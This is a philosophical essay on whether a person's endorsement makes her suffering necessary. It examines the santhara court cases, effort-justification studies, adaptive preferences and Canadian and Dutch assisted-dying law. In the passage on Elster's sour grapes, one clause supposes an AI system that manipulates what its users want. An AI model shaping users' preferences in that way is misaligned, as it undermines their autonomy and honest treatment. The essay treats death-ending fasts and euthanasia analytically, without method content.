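By this criterion, the suffering in a particular case is necessary if the Jain description fits and unnecessary if Soni's does, because a person whose relatives force them to continue isn't endorsing it. On the judges' view of the law, they didn't need to ask which description was true, or of whom. They held that nobody had shown santhara to be essential to Jainism, since the scriptures don't make it the only way to salvation. They also held that the constitutional right to life does not include a right to end one's life, even voluntarily. In August 2015 they ordered the state to stop the practice and to treat it as attempted suicide, and assisting it as abetting suicide.

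Their first reason disadvantages people who take on hardships their religion doesn't require, even though these people are more likely to have decided for themselves. Indian courts interpret the constitution as protecting a religious practice only if it is essential to the religion, so optional practices get less protection. Prakash (2023) objects to this test on other grounds, arguing that it lets the state interfere in religion and that secularism is in danger of becoming a religion itself.

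Their second reason is harder to answer, because the endorsement criterion is about suffering and santhara also involves a death. If a woman approves of her hunger, the hunger is no reason to stop her, but a state may still want to protect her life, or may worry that tolerating santhara will make other old people feel obliged to do the same. Similar worries arise over assisted dying, even where the law has its own test of intolerable suffering.

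On 31 August 2015 the Supreme Court suspended the High Court's ruling. According to The Hindu, Jain bodies had complained that the High Court did not appreciate the basic philosophy of their religion. The suspension doesn't mean the Supreme Court agreed with them. Legally India called the suspension a foregone conclusion, because without it the Jains would have lost their religious freedom while the case continued, even if they eventually won.

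Another argument in the appeal, according to The Quint, is that Soni is not a Jain and therefore doesn't know what the practice is like. That may be a fair complaint about Soni, but it would move the decision from the court to the Jain community. Under the criterion, the decision belongs to the person fasting, and neither a judge nor a devout relative can endorse her hunger for her.

The case was still before the Supreme Court when Prakash wrote about it in 2023. Jains still take the vow openly. Ramakrishnan reports in *Jain Monk Kshapakraj Munishri Shrutasagarji Maharaj Begins 'Yam Sallekhana'* that thousands of devotees came to see a monk take it in June 2026. NDTV's *How Courts Deal With Hunger Strikes* explains that a mental health law in force since May 2018 effectively decriminalised attempted suicide. But abetting suicide is still a crime under section 108 of the new criminal code,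 as LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Weekly Roundup* (2026) notes. If the Supreme Court restored the ruling today, relatives and religious teachers would probably face more legal risk than the person who took the vow.

In July 2025 the Madhya Pradesh High Court asked the parents of a three-year-old girl to respond to a petition about her death. She had a brain tumour and died after undergoing santhara, a ritual fast, according to The Week's *Death of 3-year-old girl due to 'Santhara'* (2025). LiveLaw's *MP High Court Issues Notice On PIL Over Minor's Death* reports that the petition seeks to ban the practice for children and people of unsound mind, on the grounds that only an adult who clearly understands it should undertake it. The girl's fast clearly fails the criterion of first-person endorsement, because a three-year-old can't endorse a fast and her parents' faith can't make up for that.

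Adults are harder to judge because they may be under pressure that nobody intends. Soni's petition describes visitors who revere the person who has taken the vow and treat the house as a place of pilgrimage. The visitors might never object to her stopping, but she would know that it would disappoint them all. Having time to reconsider protects her only if she feels able to use it. Someone from outside the family could ask her in private, before and after the vow, whether she wants to go on, and make sure that she can stop without shame. The state also argued that nobody had complained to the police, but this proves little because the people best placed to complain would often be the relatives under suspicion.

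### How suffering might produce approval

Many people who have been through a hard initiation praise it afterward, which nobody can do after completing santhara, because it ends in death. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance suggests an unflattering explanation for this praise, which psychologists call effort justification. A student who endures weeks of humiliation to join a fraternity and then finds its members rather dull may convince himself that they are better company than they are, so that the humiliation seems worthwhile.

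1. He knows that he chose to suffer in order to join.
2. He also notices that the fraternity isn't up to much.
3. These two thoughts clash, because sensible people don't suffer for things that aren't worth it, and the clash is unpleasant.
4. He can't undo the suffering, but he can change his opinion of the fraternity.
5. He comes to think that its members are excellent company and that the initiation was worth it.

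If this is how it works, his approval increases with his suffering even though he gets nothing more in return. A fraternity could remove new members' doubts about the initiation by making it harsher. On a simple reading of the criterion, the extra suffering would then count as necessary.

Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested the idea in 1959 on 63 college women who had volunteered to join discussions about sex. They randomly assigned the women to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, to read much milder words aloud, or to join without a test. Each woman then listened to what she thought was the group talking, but was actually a recording about the sexual behaviour of animals that the researchers had made as boring as they could. The women who had taken the embarrassing test gave the discussion an average total score of 97.6, compared with 81.8 after the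 mild test and 80.2 after no test.

The embarrassed women may have liked the group more because they were relieved or aroused, or because they assumed that a group with such a test must get more interesting later. In 1966 Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson replaced the reading with electric shocks. Stronger shocks increased women's liking for a dull discussion only if they believed the shocks were part of an entry test, so relief alone can't explain the effect. But a few minutes of shocks or embarrassment is very different from weeks of hazing. Both experiments also measured how much the women liked the group, which is only indirect evidence of whether they approved of the ordeal.

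Researchers have struggled to find the same effect in real initiations. Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas (2022) followed six sets of new members through an American fraternity's months-long induction and found little support for the idea that harsher hazing increases solidarity. Hein Lodewijkx and Joseph Syroit (1997) also found no sign among Dutch students that a harsher initiation made people like their group more. These researchers could not randomly assign the harsher treatment, and a single fraternity may be unusual. Solidarity also isn't the same as approval, since a man can be devoted to his fraternity brothers and still think the hazing was stupid.

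Dissonance theory, which underlies effort justification, is also newly in doubt. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated a related dissonance experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people, some of whom wrote an essay arguing against their own opinion. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than people who feel they have little choice, because only the first group has to justify writing the essay. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. People who argued against their own opinion did have different attitudes afterward from people who wrote a neutral essay, but dissonance may not be the reason.

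That experiment doesn't refute effort justification, because nobody in it suffered to obtain anything. It does weaken the usual explanation, that people need to justify their suffering because they chose it. It also suggests that approval might develop more simply, as when a former member tells new recruits every autumn that hazing made him a man and gradually convinces himself.

Memory can distort people's verdicts even when they have nothing to justify. In 2003, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman reported a trial of 682 patients having a colonoscopy. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than what had come before. Despite the added discomfort, these patients rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale, and were somewhat more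 likely to return for another colonoscopy. The usual explanation is that people judge a painful episode mostly by its worst and last moments and largely ignore how long it lasted.

Half a point is a small difference, and the patients were rating how bad the procedure was, not whether it was worth having. But anyone who decides afterwards whether an ordeal was worthwhile has to weigh what she gained against how bad she remembers it being. The organiser could therefore improve her verdict by adding a milder half-hour at the end. If only her later verdict counted, the longer ordeal would be easier to justify than the shorter one.

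### When to trust approval after an ordeal

This evidence is too weak to justify ignoring everyone who is glad to have been through an ordeal. The early experiments on effort justification were small, and the studies of real initiations gave it little support. Every opinion has causes, including opposition to hazing, so approval isn't suspect just because something caused it. It becomes suspect when its cause would have produced it even if the ordeal had been worthless, as with the school that teaches pupils to be grateful for copying out lines.

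A fraternity could test whether the harshest parts of its initiation have any benefit by sparing a random half of its recruits from them. If those recruits were as close to each other a year later, and as glad to have joined, as the other half, the harshest parts probably contributed nothing, even if the recruits who went through them spoke of them warmly. Asking members whether they would put a younger brother through the same treatment would be easier but less reliable.

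Religious believers often have a better defence against the charge of effort justification than fraternity members do. Suppose a man vows in spring to carry a kavadi if his daughter recovers. She does, he carries it the following winter, and he says afterwards that he was right to keep his word. He gave that reason before he suffered, so the ordeal can't have produced it. Effort justification might explain a reason he gave only afterwards, such as that the pain had made him a better father.

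His defence is weaker if this was his first kavadi, because he didn't know what it would be like when he made the vow. A man who has done it nine times knows, but those nine ordeals may have shaped his reasons for the tenth. It would help to ask both first-timers and veterans. If first-timers give the same reasons beforehand as veterans give afterwards, the suffering probably didn't produce those reasons. Their upbringing may have, since these men live among families who keep photographs of past kavadis on the wall, but that is a separate objection.

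Effort justification, where it occurs, pushes people to approve of what they have endured, and so does an admiring audience. Someone who rejects an ordeal despite both pressures is therefore especially credible. Gautama had endured severe hunger, and his five admirers would leave him if he ate, but he still concluded that the fasting was useless. A Jain who has begun a santhara may have similar reasons to keep approving of it. If she asks for food, the people around her should believe her and give it to her, despite her vow.

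## Deprivation that people come to accept

The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to people who have been deprived for so long that they no longer complain. His best-known example is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. According to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, 45.6% of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent", although Indian widows tended to be particularly badly fed and cared for. Sen concluded that the widows had quietly accepted their deprivation, so measuring welfare by complaints would give badly wrong results.

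The endorsement criterion seems open to the same mistake. If living through hardship leads people to accept it, those who have suffered most may be the most willing to endorse their suffering.

### What the 1944 survey shows

Lal and Seal published the survey in 1949 as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Nussbaum took the percentages from Sen and doesn't give the number or ages of the widows and widowers. Their ages matter because the two groups are seldom alike. Jensen reports in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* that about 55% of Indian women over sixty were widows, while only 15% of men that age were widowers, partly because husbands were typically six years older than their wives. Widowers who remarry also drop out of the count, and those who remain may be older or sicker than most men.

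It also matters who answered the questions. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) warn in *Morbidity in India since 1944* that in Indian health surveys one member of a household may answer for another. If a widow's brother-in-law told the interviewer that she was fine, his answer is evidence of how little attention he paid to her, not of what she had accepted.

The claim that the widows were really in poor health rests on what people know about widows in general, and later evidence on that is mixed. *Widowhood and poverty in rural India* (1997) found no sign that widows were concentrated in households with low spending per person. Jensen found that they were worse off once he allowed for household size, and that they often got an unequal share of what the household had, which a household average can't show.

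Sen was more careful with another survey of the same famine, which seemed to show that more men than women had died. It had asked people who were receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, points out that many of those questioned were women, who usually have more men than women in their immediate family because they have husbands. More complete records showed about the usual balance of deaths. The widows' answers deserve similar scrutiny. The gap of 45.6% to 2.5% is too large to ignore, but quiet acceptance is only one possible explanation for it.

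Sen later made the broader claim that people with schooling and access to doctors learn to recognise illnesses that others regard as normal. People in Kerala live longer and are better educated than people in Bihar, yet they report far more illness, and Americans report more still. But when Srinivasan and colleagues compared individuals instead of states, using a 2014 national survey, they found that poorer people reported more illness. They also describe an earlier analysis in which Indians with no education were 2.5 times as likely as the most educated to say they had recently been sick. These findings don't compare widows with widowers, but they count against the idea that poor people generally fail to notice when they are ill. Poor people may still understate their illness, since someone who is ill four times as often as her landlord might report being ill only twice as often.

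Even if the figures were accurate, they would not show that the widows endorsed how they lived, because the interviewers asked about their health and not whether they approved of their lives. Sen himself draws a similar distinction in *The Standard of Living* (1985). A person can say without contradiction that she still values something, doesn't have it, and has learned to be happy without it. She could therefore be happy and still consider her deprivation unacceptable.

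Adaptation can also remove the suffering altogether. Nussbaum quotes a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife remembers the filthy women's quarters of her husband's house. A doctor assumed they caused her constant pain, but she thought so little of herself that the neglect didn't seem unjust and rarely hurt. On Brady's definition, she wasn't suffering from the neglect because she didn't mind it. A rule against unnecessary suffering therefore wouldn't protect her, no matter who decides what is necessary. Sen argues that an underfed or overworked person is deprived regardless of how she feels. If he is right, people need a separate rule about food, health and safety that applies whether or not they suffer.

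### Elster's fox, Nussbaum's list and Khader's conversation

An adaptive preference is one that a person formed by adjusting to poor options and probably would not have formed with better ones. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such preferences, and so about which endorsements to discount.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He objects that the fox changed his mind through a process the fox neither chose nor noticed. Suppose a woman wanted to leave her husband, learned that her parents wouldn't take her back, and soon began to think that divorced women are always miserable. Elster would discount her approval of the marriage, but not a monk's approval of his bare cell if the monk had deliberately trained himself to want less. He treats deliberate manipulation by someone else as a separate problem,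 which would presumably include an AI system that shapes what its users want.

Elster proposes that if someone wants to do something, and is free both to do it and not to do it, then necessity can't have shaped her desire. But a desire shaped by necessity might persist after the person becomes free. In the fable, the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and he might still believe this after someone brings him a ladder.

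Nussbaum thinks that Elster's account misses most of the important cases. Unlike the fox, a woman who has never imagined leaving her husband hasn't given up a desire to leave. The account also covers harmless changes of mind. As a child Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she sees nothing wrong with having adjusted to the voice she has. Nussbaum argues that we need a view about what people are entitled to in order to explain why a woman's adjustment to beatings is different.

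Nussbaum proposes a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and safe from violence. She would discount people's acceptance of suffering when it means going without one of these. For example, Vasanti, an Indian woman she met, stayed for years with an abusive husband because she thought abuse was part of a woman's lot. Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln, didn't protest when women were paid less than men for heavier work. Nussbaum's list protects what people are able to do and leaves them free not to do it, so a devotee who has plenty of food but chooses to fast hasn't lost any capability on the list.

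The cases of Vasanti and Jayamma are weaker evidence against the endorsement criterion than they seem. Vasanti hated being beaten. Jayamma thought the wages would never change and didn't waste energy on being upset. Both were resigned to their treatment, but resignation isn't endorsement, just as young athletes don't endorse abuse by putting up with it from their coaches.

Nussbaum also visited severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They knew no other way to live and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme taught them about health, they demanded clean water and a health visitor, and they wouldn't have chosen to go back. Their earlier contentment was uninformed, so it would not have counted as reflective endorsement.

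In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader presumes that people generally seek their own basic flourishing. If a woman accepts something that damages her, and her preference developed in bad conditions, an aid worker has reason to suspect she might change her mind in better ones, but then has to ask her. A woman who eats last and goes hungry may think she deserves less food. Or she may want the food as much as anyone but eat last to keep the peace with in-laws who control the house, in which case a talk about self-worth would be useless and a job might help. Khader would discount an endorsement only provisionally, and would give the woman a say in what flourishing involves. It is less clear what the aid worker should think if the woman listens, gets the job and still chooses to eat last.

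### In defence of adapting

Donald Bruckner, in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009), argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's endorsement distinguishes these from the rest. A man who can't afford to travel may come to love his garden. If he knows how that happened and is still glad to spend his summers there, he has good reason to garden. Bruckner's view is close to the endorsement criterion but easier to accept, because it concerns which preferences are worth pursuing, so the man can be right to garden even if his poverty is unfair.

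Dale Dorsey goes further in "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017), arguing that when an adaptive preference shouldn't count, adaptation is not the reason. Suppose two women approve of working in a dusty mill, one because it is the only job in town and the other after turning down six offers. If neither knows what the dust does to lungs, that ignorance makes both approvals defective. If both know and want the wages anyway, it is hard to see why the six offers should make one woman's judgment better than the other's.

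Dorsey is probably right about that, but adaptation can still be a warning sign. If the first woman would have come to approve of whatever job she got, her approval is weak evidence about the mill. The same was true of the pupils whose school taught them to be grateful for copying out lines.

In her work on disability, including *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes worries about whose preferences people dismiss as adaptive. When disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, others often reply that they have merely adapted. Barnes argues that this reply assumes what it is supposed to prove, because the listener calls the preference adaptive only after deciding that disability makes life worse. A hostile society could use the same reply to dismiss gay people who are happy to be gay. Everyone has adapted to some limits, and as Nussbaum notes, most children who want to fly like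 birds give up the idea and are no worse off.

### The disability paradox

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. They called this the disability paradox because outsiders expected such lives to be bad. The interviewees said their quality of life depended on whether they had found a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on how they got on with the people around them.

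The interviews couldn't show how these people would have felt without their disabilities, and nearly half gave a lower rating. People can also rate their lives as good without endorsing everything in them. A man who enjoys his life and has no wish to walk can still want relief from the pain in his shoulders.

Some suspect that disabled people have lowered their standards for what counts as a good life. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) partly avoided this problem by asking 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people about their mood at random moments during a week. The two groups' moods were similar, though healthy people had expected the patients to feel much worse. Richard Lucas (2007) found less adaptation in two large surveys that had followed people since before they became disabled. After the onset of disability, these people's life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations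 and recovered little over the following years.

Lucas's results suggest that many people don't get used to a disability, but they also give some support to disabled people's testimony. If people who became disabled simply learned to call any life satisfactory, their ratings should have recovered. Outsiders' guesses are not obviously more reliable than that testimony. Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues reported in 2021 that 82.4% of the 714 American doctors they surveyed thought people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. Many of those doctors had never lived with a disability, whereas a woman who lost her sight at thirty has lived both with and without one.

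### A wife who decides to stay

L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), sets out conditions under which a person has the last word on how well her life is going for her. Her endorsement of her life must be informed, meaning that no further facts would change her view. It must also be autonomous, so it can't be the product of indoctrination or other conditioning that undermined her ability to judge for herself. Sumner would accept her word unless there is reason to doubt it. His conditions are a good account of what "on reflection" could require, though he is writing about welfare and doesn't say that endorsement makes suffering necessary.

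A woman of fifty-five might have a husband who mocks her in front of guests and sometimes goes weeks without speaking to her. Her sister offers her a room. A lawyer tells her she would get half the house, and a counsellor introduces her to women who left such men and are glad they did. She stays with her sister for three months, sleeps better than she has in years, and goes home. She says she promised before God to stay with him, and that keeping the promise matters more to her than being happy.

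She is as well informed as anyone could reasonably ask, and she has tried leaving, so Elster's test gives no reason to discount her choice to stay. It is harder to decide whether she is autonomous. Her mother and her priest taught her that a good wife endures, but everyone learns values from somebody, and she can state the case against staying as well as her sister can. She is autonomous if that means being able to question what she was taught, but not if it means never having learned to put a husband first.

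Anyone judging whether she endorses her suffering should first ask what she is endorsing. She would be delighted to keep her promise to a husband who was kind to her, so by the test of the less painful route, her husband's contempt isn't part of what she values. Nor is it a means to anything she wants. She endorses staying with him given how he behaves, which is like choosing to live in a flood-prone village because her family is there. It would be strange to conclude from that choice that the floods are necessary. Her husband's contempt, unlike the floods, is also something he could decide to stop.

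A different woman might think that bearing contempt patiently brings her closer to God, just as a man might think that carrying a kavadi brings him closer. She would be endorsing the suffering itself, so it would be necessary under the criterion as stated.

### Weak conditions and strong conditions

Her case shows the main dilemma for the criterion. If the conditions on endorsement are weak, requiring only that a person have the facts, a way out and the ability to weigh reasons, a society can secure endorsement by raising people to want the lives it has planned for them. Nussbaum quotes John Stuart Mill's claim that men wanted a wife to be "not a forced slave but a willing one" and used girls' whole education to that end. The better such an education works, the less of the resulting suffering the criterion counts as unnecessary.

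If instead an endorsement counts only when the person formed her values in fair conditions, somebody has to decide which conditions are fair. He is likely to find that people who share his values have reflected properly and that the others have been conditioned. The wife's opinion would make no difference, because he would already have decided the matter from a theory about marriage. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, makes a similar complaint, comparing Sen to people who claim to know that we don't really want the fatty food we buy. The complaint would be fair against an official who removed the wife from her home and told her she would be grateful once she had overcome her upbringing, but it is unfair to the programme in Andhra Pradesh, which gave women information they were free to ignore.

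Richard Brandt tried to avoid the dilemma by relying on facts alone. He counted only the desires that survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly thinks through the relevant facts without praise, blame or pressure from anyone in authority. One of his examples is a man who grew up poor during the Depression, became rich, and still made his family unhappy by eating stale bread and buying second-hand clothes. Brandt expected that the man's exaggerated desire to save would fade once he understood where it came from.

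Nussbaum replies that facts can't show that a desire to save is exaggerated unless we already have a view about how much money matters. She also doubts that the therapy would remove only the desires that Brandt disliked. He wanted to get rid of prejudices that people absorb from their culture, but people learn to hate cruelty and love free speech in much the same way.

Asking people who have lived both ways avoids some of the difficulty, and it worked well in Andhra Pradesh. But people also adapt to whichever life they end up in. Women who left their husbands may have come to value independence partly because they now live alone, and women who went back may have come to value loyalty. Even if nine out of ten women who left are glad they did, the wife might not be glad if she left.

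No single set of conditions for accepting what people say about their own situation seems right for every purpose. A competent adult's wish to stay in her home should have to meet only weak conditions to stop others from removing her for her own good, since wrongly overriding her would take away her control over her life. A charity that wants to close its shelter because local women say they don't need it should require much more. It would have to know that they had heard of the shelter, could get there and weren't answering in front of their husbands. Even then it should probably keep a few beds, because people change their minds.

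### What her approval does not permit

Although the wife's endorsement gives her sister a reason to stop arguing, it doesn't give her husband permission to mock her. She has decided to live with his contempt, but it would still be wrong even if she came to think it had made her a better person. Calling her suffering "necessary" hides this difference, because people usually assume that nobody is to blame for causing necessary suffering.

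Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn spent eight years in Soviet prisons and labour camps and came to believe that the experience had saved his soul. In *The Gulag Archipelago* he wrote, "Bless you, prison, for having been in my life!" He was informed, had thought about it for years, and was under no pressure to say it, so his suffering counts as necessary under the criterion. That doesn't mean Stalin was entitled to imprison him, or that a government should imprison other people for the same benefit. Immediately after blessing prison, Solzhenitsyn imagines the dead replying that this is easy for a survivor to say.

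One could change the criterion so that wrongly inflicted suffering is never necessary, whatever the victim thinks of it. That gives the right answer about Stalin, but it makes the criterion depend on a theory of what people may do to each other, which it was meant to avoid. It seems simpler to limit what endorsement can do. A person's approval can be a reason for others not to rescue her against her will, but it can't justify the harm or cancel what the person who inflicted it owes her.

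Jayamma's endorsement also covers only her own suffering. If she sincerely decided that lower pay was fine, the other women at the kiln would still be underpaid, and her employer couldn't use her approval to justify underpaying them. Similarly, a man who is glad to use a wheelchair hasn't approved of the steps outside the town hall.

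## Assisted dying laws that let the patient judge the suffering

A patient who asks for an assisted death rejects her suffering, whereas Solzhenitsyn looked back on his and blessed it. In Canada, that rejection has legal force. Section 241.2 of the *Criminal Code* allows medical assistance in dying (MAID) only if a person's condition causes suffering that is "intolerable to them" and that nobody can relieve under conditions they consider acceptable.

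This resembles the "only if" half of the endorsement criterion, under which suffering that a person doesn't endorse is unnecessary. The Canadian test has no counterpart to the "if" half, since nothing in the section treats suffering as necessary when a patient tolerates it.

### The Canadian and Dutch tests

The Netherlands has allowed euthanasia by statute since 2002, but the law requires a physician, and not just the patient, to be satisfied that the suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement.

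| Question | Canada | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Is the suffering bad enough? | It must be intolerable to the patient | The physician must be satisfied that it is unbearable |
| Could anything else relieve it? | Nothing the patient considers acceptable | Physician and patient must agree that there is no reasonable alternative |
| Which conditions qualify? | A serious and incurable condition with advanced, irreversible decline, but not mental illness alone | Any suffering with a medical basis, including mental illness |
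| Is there a minimum wait? | 90 days, unless natural death is reasonably foreseeable or the patient is about to lose capacity | No |

The Netherlands and Canada legalised assisted dying for different reasons. In 1984 the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that a doctor might be excused for ending a patient's life because the duty to preserve life conflicted with the duty to relieve suffering. The later statute protects doctors from prosecution and gives patients no right to euthanasia, so it makes sense that the doctor has to be convinced. Canada's Supreme Court, in *Carter v Canada* (2015), started from the patient's constitutional rights. It added that patients do not have to undergo treatments they find unacceptable.

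Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) counts 16,499 assisted deaths in 2024, or 5.1% of all deaths. For 95.6% of these people, natural death was reasonably foreseeable. According to the Dutch health ministry's *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026), a letter to parliament, Dutch doctors reported 10,341 cases in 2025, or 5.97% of deaths. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which check every case afterwards, don't know exactly why the number keeps rising, but think changing views of patient autonomy play a part.

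### A patient who refuses a treatment that would probably help

Imagine a retired carpenter of seventy with an incurable disease of the spine. He can't walk, dress himself or hold a tool, and he is in constant pain, but he isn't dying. A specialist offers him an implant that would probably halve the pain without restoring any movement. He has already had four operations and refuses a fifth.

In Canada, two practitioners would judge whether his disease is incurable and his decline irreversible, while he would judge whether the pain is tolerable and whether another operation is an acceptable way to relieve it. Because his death isn't foreseeable, the practitioners must also discuss the available treatments with him and agree that he has given them "serious consideration". He can still qualify if he considers the implant and decides not to try it.

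A Dutch physician would have to decide whether the implant is a reasonable alternative by weighing the likely relief against the burden of the operation on the patient. If the operation would probably halve his pain, he seems to have a prospect of improvement, and the physician would have good grounds to refuse the request for assisted death. If it had a one in ten chance of working and took months to recover from, the patient could probably decline it and still meet the test, because Dutch patients with physical illnesses don't have to try every treatment.

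Dutch law is stricter about mental suffering. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of Boudewijn Chabot, a psychiatrist who had assisted the death of a physically healthy woman of fifty. Both her sons had died, and she had declined treatment for her grief. The court held that suffering like hers could in principle qualify, but not if the patient had freely refused a realistic alternative. It convicted Chabot because no independent colleague had examined the woman, but imposed no punishment.

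The two laws may be closer in practice than on paper. Canadian practitioners must themselves conclude that a patient meets every requirement, and nobody has to provide MAID. Health Canada reports that practitioners turned down 1,327 requests in 2024, including 402 in which they found that the patient did not meet the suffering requirement. This finding is surprising because the requirement depends on whether the patient finds the suffering intolerable and whether the patient considers any means of relieving it acceptable. Some patients may have said that they would accept another treatment. In other cases the practitioner may have thought that something other than the illness was causing the suffering.

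### Why Canada excludes mental illness

Canada's exclusion of people whose only condition is a mental illness is due to expire on 17 March 2027. In late October 2026 the government introduced Bill C-41 to keep the exclusion indefinitely. The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reports that MPs voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to committee. Both houses must pass it before the March deadline. The bill would also allow advance requests by people who expect to lose capacity, but the justice minister told Western Standard that a patient who was still content would not qualify (*Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access*).

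Lisa Marr, a retired paramedic in Nova Scotia, has lived with mental illness for more than five decades and has seen over twenty psychiatrists. In CityNews' *A stab in the back* (2026), she argues that MAID should be an option for people whom no treatment helps. The government's reasons for not allowing this are that doctors disagree about when a mental illness is irremediable, and that people who can't get mental health care might turn to MAID instead. It doesn't deny that she finds her suffering intolerable.

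Sanjeev Sockalingam, chief medical officer of the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, told CityNews that assessors find it very difficult to predict who will recover. Tim Holland, a doctor who provides MAID, replied that prognosis is difficult in physical illness too, and that doctors can manage it in both. Marr can't settle this disagreement by reporting how she feels, because it is about what will happen to her. The exclusion also prevents anyone else from settling it in her case. She could not qualify even if every psychiatrist in the country agreed that no treatment would work, although the carpenter could qualify after refusing one that probably would.

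The Dutch assess euthanasia requests from psychiatric patients case by case. ANP's *Aantal meldingen van euthanasie gestegen tot boven de 10.000* reports that 174 people with psychiatric conditions died by euthanasia in 2025, down from 219 the year before.

### How often patients change their minds

A patient's judgment of her suffering can change as she adjusts to an illness or gets better care. According to Health Canada, 692 people withdrew their requests for medical assistance in dying in 2024, 68 of them immediately before the procedure. Nearly half of those who gave a reason had accepted some other way to relieve their suffering, most often medication.

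Withdrawals are still uncommon. About 4% of people whose requests ended in either MAID or withdrawal withdrew. The rate was 2.5% among those whose death was foreseeable and almost 14% among the rest. People who were not close to death may have had more to gain from other treatment, but they also had longer to reconsider. The median time between request and death was 118 days for them and 15 days for dying patients, which may partly explain why so few dying patients withdrew. These figures are decent evidence that people who make a formal request usually mean it, but they don't measure how many of those who died would have changed their minds later.

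Thoughts of an assisted death are much less stable than requests for one. Ezekiel Emanuel, Diane Fairclough and Linda Emanuel (2000) interviewed 988 terminally ill Americans, of whom 10.6% were seriously considering euthanasia or assisted suicide for themselves. When they interviewed the survivors again some months later, half of those who had been considering it no longer were, and a similar number of others had started to.

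Being approved for assisted dying can change a patient's judgment of their own suffering. Lieve Thienpont and colleagues (2015) followed 100 Belgian psychiatric patients who had requested euthanasia. Doctors approved 48 of them, and 35 went ahead. Eight of the other 13 postponed or cancelled because knowing they had the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. Something similar may happen in Canada, where 1,661 people who had requested MAID died of other causes in 2024 without choosing a date. This complicates the case for refusing people until their judgment is stable, because approval makes life tolerable again for some of them.

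### When poverty and loneliness make illness intolerable

In April 2022 CTV News reported the death by MAID of a 51-year-old Ontario woman with severe chemical sensitivities. She and her supporters had spent two years looking for affordable housing free of cigarette smoke and cleaning fumes. Poverty alone doesn't qualify anyone for MAID, since the illness, disability or decline must cause the suffering. Her illness did cause her suffering, but it did so because of where she lived, and suitable housing could have relieved it on terms she accepted.

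Disability organisations fear that assessors will mistake a lack of options for a free judgment. In September 2024 Inclusion Canada and several other groups asked an Ontario court to strike down MAID for people whose death is not foreseeable. They argue that the law offers death to disabled people when others would get help to live, and that some accept because they are poor or lack support. Assessors may also agree too readily that a disabled person's life is intolerable, because outsiders tend to judge such lives badly.

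The official figures give some support to both sides. Among MAID recipients whose death was not foreseeable, 28.3% lived in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, barely more than the 27.1% of all Canadians who died of natural causes. But 37.3% lived in the fifth of neighbourhoods with the least stable housing and households, compared with 28.2% of those who died naturally. Practitioners listed loneliness or isolation as a source of suffering for 44.7% of these MAID recipients, about twice the share among recipients whose death was foreseeable, though never as the only source.

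Health Canada warns that neighbourhood figures don't describe individuals. A poor woman may live in a prosperous suburb, for example. The practitioners who provided MAID also reported that only 410 recipients had needed palliative care and not received it, and that most of those could have had it. These reports don't cover whether recipients could pay their rent, and they come from practitioners who had already decided that the patient qualified.

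Pressure from relatives is another worry. About half of Canadian recipients felt that they were a burden on others. In the Netherlands an independent doctor must see the patient, but EFE's *La eutanasia supera por primera vez el 6% del total de muertes* reports that the review committees keep finding that relatives were in the room during this conversation, which should be private. A patient who thinks she is burdening her relatives may find it hard to admit any doubt in front of them.

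### The patient's authority over her own life

The usual reply to these objections begins with the view, which nearly everyone accepts, that a competent adult may refuse medical treatment even if she will die without it. If the carpenter may refuse the implant, it seems harsh to require it before he can have an assisted death. He has to live with the pain, and he knows better than his doctor what a fifth operation would put him through. The preamble to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code* (2016), which legalised MAID, recognises the autonomy of people in such conditions.

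This shows that nobody may operate on him against his will, but not that anyone must help him die. Unlike a person who refuses treatment, a person who requests an assisted death needs somebody else to act. Whoever acts can reasonably want to be convinced as well, which is a point in favour of the Dutch test.

Kayla Wiebe and Amy Mullin (2023) argue that patients can choose autonomously even when their options are unjust, and that refusing them MAID while they wait for better conditions only prolongs their suffering. Refusing the Ontario woman would not have given her a flat. Their argument is a strong defence of a doctor who has run out of ways to help, but a much weaker defence of the government, which could have housed her. Like the wife's decision to stay with her contemptuous husband, the woman's decision doesn't excuse the people who left her with such poor choices.

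### Reducing suffering and doing good

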